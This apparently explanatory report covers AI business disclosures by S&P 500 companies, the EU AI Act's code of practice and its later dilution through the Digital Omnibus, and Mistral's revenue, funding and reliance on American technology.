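Heikkilä wrote the September 2025 analysis of company documents with Chris Cook and Clara Murray, whose names are missing from the Irish Times reprint. The analysis covered businesses that buy AI as well as those that make it. They used AI tools to sort what S&P 500 companies had said about AI in annual reports and on investor calls. Cook told Snoddy that the technology is very good at searching and categorising but "cannot exercise judgements", so the newsroom has to limit it to those two tasks.

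The Irish Times reports that in the 12 months before publication, 374 of the companies mentioned AI on a call, and 87% of the calls were wholly positive about it. The annual reports were more negative. More than half of the S&P 500 named cybersecurity as an AI risk in 2024. The next most common worry was that a company's own AI projects would fail, and 174 annual reports included legal or regulatory concerns.

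Meta, for example, has regularly praised AI's benefits and spent billions on a team to build superintelligence, yet it cautioned in its annual report that there was "no assurance" that AI would help its business. Both can be sincere, since the warning offers legal protection and the praise is part of a sales pitch. Companies can make even a modest use of AI sound like a success on a call. Coca-Cola was enthusiastic in February 2025, when its main use of AI was to make a television commercial.

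The article's main conclusion is that companies are clearer about AI's risks than its benefits. The duty to disclose risks also affects this result, because companies have no similar duty to measure benefits such as the time a chatbot saves. The reporters found the expected benefits harder to categorise than the risks because most, such as higher productivity, were so vague. The vagueness could mean that AI had achieved little, or that companies had not measured their gains or preferred to keep them from competitors.

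Some companies could point to a specific benefit. The animal health company Zoetis was using AI to speed up medical tests for horses, and the manufacturer Dover was using it to track hail-damaged vehicles through their repairs. The clearest gains often went to businesses that supply the AI boom. The energy companies First Solar and Entergy said the boom was raising demand, and Caterpillar was selling equipment for data centres. Their sales are good evidence that technology companies are spending heavily, but not that those companies' customers are becoming more productive.

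The article also cites research led by Aditya Challapally at the MIT Media Lab, which found that 95% of trials of generative AI in the workplace failed. Challapally said executives often described an internal tool as very successful when employees were not using it at all. If that is common, executives could overstate the benefit on earnings calls without meaning to.

Fortune returned to the figure of 374 companies in 2026, in an article about why AI's benefits were not appearing in broader measures of productivity. It compared this with the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The article also says that most of the 374 companies described their own use of AI as entirely positive, but the 87% in the original analysis is a share of calls, not companies, and refers to the tone of those calls.

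## Mistral, the EU AI Act and the pressure to loosen it

Heikkilä has a confirmed byline on only one Financial Times report on these subjects, a 25 March 2025 article about lawmakers who feared that Brussels was diluting the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The newspaper's February 2026 interview with Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has no confirmed author. Two pieces from November 2025, one on plans to soften the Act and a feature on how the EU "botched" it, have no confirmed author either. Heikkilä had covered AI policy for Politico and may have worked on some of these, but that is a guess.

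### The lawmakers' letter

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Those rules are brief, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, had independent experts write a code of practice explaining how companies could comply. The third draft came out in March 2025.

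Current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the Act then wrote in protest to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. PYMNTS's *EU Lawmakers Warn Against Weakening AI Regulations* (2025) summarised the Financial Times article the same day. *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) credited the newspaper with first reporting the letter and published its full text.

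The lawmakers objected to changes in which risks a company must test for. In the first draft, providers of the most powerful models had to treat large-scale disinformation as a "systemic risk". The second draft replaced this with large-scale manipulation that threatened democratic values, and both drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights to a list that companies could choose to consider.

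They had a strong legal point. Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A voluntary code can't remove a duty set by the law it explains, but it can encourage companies and regulators to neglect that duty.

Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules*, which draws on the Financial Times article, also cites Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who had said in February that the draft code imposed "unworkable and technically unfeasible requirements". Virkkunen wanted the code to help businesses, including small ones, and not to add barriers.

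Comparing the drafts confirms the change, but the motive is harder to establish. The article linked the debate in Brussels to lobbying by technology companies and Donald Trump, but Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory, told Meyer only that he thought there was pressure from the United States. The Commission said it would reserve its position until the final draft.

The final code gave the lawmakers part of what they wanted. It names four risks that companies must always assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, and assess any they identify. This brings discrimination back into the process, but the company makes the first judgement about whether the risk exists. Lawmakers still complained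 about last-minute removals from the text, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### What the Act requires and what the code adds

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the Act's rules for general-purpose models into two tiers. All providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two duties, which helps a company like Mistral. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a systemic risk.

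The second tier covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters in a model by the number of text fragments in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and fall under the stricter rules.

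The code turns these duties into procedures.

| Chapter | Who it is for | What signatories agree to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers, with the exemption for open models | Complete a standard form on the model's design, training data and energy use, and keep it up to date |
| Copyright | All providers | Respect paywalls and machine-readable opt-outs when collecting data, and handle complaints from rights holders |
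| Safety and security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, test against it, report the results to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model from theft |

ETCentric's *EU Releases AI Practices Code to Help with Legal Compliance* describes the copyright chapter as a ban on training with unauthorised material. That description is too broad, because EU law generally lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out.

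Signing the code is optional and creates no new legal obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and, according to another firm, Gilbert + Tobin, has to show how its own measures comply. The code therefore appeals to companies mainly because it gives them a predictable way to satisfy the regulator.

### From the missed deadline to the Digital Omnibus

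The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) described heavy lobbying by the US government. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the US mission to the EU had asked the Commission to shorten the draft and delete parts of it.

On 3 July, 46 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year postponement, according to Value the Markets' *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply*. The Commission refused, as the title of King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025) indicates, and published the code on 10 July. The technology trade group CCIA still called it a "disproportionate burden" in a statement quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025).

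By early August the Commission's list of signatories to the code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral could sign both the call for a later deadline and the code without contradiction, because it could still want the code's protection once the Commission had refused to move the deadline.

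The campaign had more success with other parts of the law. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on a draft it had seen, that the Commission was considering changes to the Act after a backlash from large technology companies and the US government. Nolan (2025) relayed the story in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*. Later that month the Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus, which confirmed the plan but not the newspaper's explanation for it.

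The European Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Talks with member states broke down, but the two sides later reached a provisional deal on 7 May, reported in Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July. The table combines the original timetable with the new dates from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

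| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
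| Ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay therefore doesn't postpone the duties that OpenAI, Google and the other companies in Heikkilä's March report have as model developers. It mainly helps businesses that make or use AI for sensitive decisions, including model developers that sell such systems.

Some changes are permanent. A provider can decide that a system used in a high-risk area such as recruitment is not itself high-risk. It must still register the system publicly but can now disclose less about it, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says this makes it harder for outsiders to check the provider's decision. The deal also moved AI in machinery towards that industry's own safety rules.

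### Whether delay was justified

The best argument for delay was that companies could not prepare for rules nobody had finished explaining. Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *AI developers see final iteration of EU code of practice* that when the code appeared, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines for developers or a template for describing training data. The template arrived on 24 July, nine days before the duties began. High-risk systems still lacked technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The business leaders cited these gaps in arguing for postponement, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

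Critics also thought the law expensive to run and badly designed. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* objects that each country needs at least one authority with an in-depth understanding of subjects from data protection to cybersecurity, when even the EU's central offices struggle to hire people with that knowledge. Patrick Van Eecke, a lawyer at Cooley, told the Financial Times that the Commission's "fundamental error" was to treat AI as a product when it is a constantly changing process, according to Cooley's *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI* (2025). This is an argument for rewriting the Act, since delaying it by two years would not address his objection.

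*EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) defended the timetable for general-purpose models. It attributed the code's lateness partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. If so, postponing the law because the code was late would have rewarded those critics. A last-minute delay would also have been unfair to companies that had already paid for lawyers and testing, and left their customers unsure which rules would eventually apply.

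Safety is another reason to keep the timetable, because developers were releasing stronger models every few months. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) adds that other governments can learn from the EU's attempt even if they choose lighter rules. Csernatoni's *The EU’s AI Power Play* (2025) warns that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a rule-maker.

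The case for delay was much weaker for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. Developers of new models had the code before their duties began, and then a full year before the Commission could fine them. A hospital supplier facing the high-risk rules had no finished standards to work from. The Omnibus roughly follows this division, although a shorter delay might have been enough. A study described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* calls the Act a "rigidity trap", meaning that it is hard to adapt but not hard to remove, and calls the recent changes a "partial retreat".

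Heikkilä's confirmed report appeared more than three months before the business leaders' letter, so it does not cover the two-year delay. It covers the related question of how much the code should require, and its main news is the lawmakers' warning. It does not present the companies' arguments about guidance and cost.

### Mistral's sales

Some supporters of delay argued that the rules would make it harder for European companies to compete with American and Chinese rivals. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the obvious test of that argument, and its sales have grown very quickly while the Act has been in force.

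Mensch told the Financial Times on 11 February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue run rate was "north of $400m", up from $20mn a year earlier, according to Sharecast News (2026). He was aiming for $1bn by the end of the year. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains that the run rate is the previous month's sales multiplied by 12, so $400mn means sales of about $33mn in January 2026, and $20mn means about $1.7mn a year before.

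If sales grew by the same percentage each month, that percentage was about 28%. Sales for the 12 months to January 2026 would then total about $143mn, just over a third of the run rate. The true total depends on how the growth was spread over the year, and one large payment in January could have inflated the run rate.

The distinction between run rate and annual revenue also matters for the target. A run rate of $1bn in December 2026 requires sales of about $83mn that month. With steady growth from January's $33mn, Mistral would take in about $660mn over the calendar year. But Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026) reports that Mensch told the World Economic Forum in Davos that revenue should pass €1bn in 2026. Either he expected much faster growth or someone confused the two measures.

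An earlier Financial Times figure is also hard to reconcile with the others. The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth* relayed the paper's 2025 report that annual sales had probably passed $100mn and that revenue had tripled since the start of that year. Tripling a run rate of $20mn gives only $60mn. The Financial Times may have counted newly signed contracts, but the mismatch is a reason not to plot all these figures together.

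Investors have since become more optimistic. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3bn at a valuation of more than €21bn, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Its valuation a year earlier was about €11.7bn. The increase reflects what investors expect Mistral to earn, so it isn't evidence that the company will reach its sales target.

### How independent Mistral can be

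Much of the demand for Mistral's models comes from customers who worry about relying on American technology. The EU buys more than 80% of its digital services from foreign providers, most of them American, according to *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* (The Decoder). Mistral's customers include the chip equipment maker ASML, the bank HSBC and several European governments. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry agreed to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure (TIME, 2026).

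The worry became more concrete when Washington cut off access to a leading US model. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, thought this made Mistral more appealing, but noted that the company still trailed the best developers and depended on American technology. Open weights offer protection because a customer that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever a foreign government decides, although the customer may lose later updates.

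Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral could supply models, software and computing power with no American company involved. But some of its services still run on large US cloud companies' servers, and its own data centres use American chips. The Financial Times' *Mistral raises $830mn to build Nvidia-powered AI centres in Europe*, from March 2026, describes a site near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia processors. Mistral is also spending €1.2bn on data centres in Sweden that should open in 2027. Owning data centres protects Mistral if a cloud company withdraws service, but it would still need Nvidia's chips and the US government's permission to expand.

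Mistral plans 200 megawatts of computing capacity across Europe by the end of 2027. That is less than 1% of the 25 gigawatts that, according to Semafor, the United States already had for AI in July 2026. Looser rules would do little to close this gap. Csernatoni recommends more investment and European infrastructure. Mistral, in its policy programme *European AI*, asks for joint doctorates between universities and companies and for incentives to keep researchers in Europe.

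Mistral previewed its newest flagship model, ML4, on 6 October 2026. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) presents it as a bet on European sovereignty in a race between American and Chinese open models. Mistral released the weights later that month, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026), which stresses the control this gives companies over their cybersecurity. The Greek magazine LiFO's *Made in Europe στην AI* (2026) reported Mistral's claim that ML4 would be the strongest open model from outside China. That claim implies that European customers who want the most capable open model would have to choose a Chinese one, and it doesn't cover the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.
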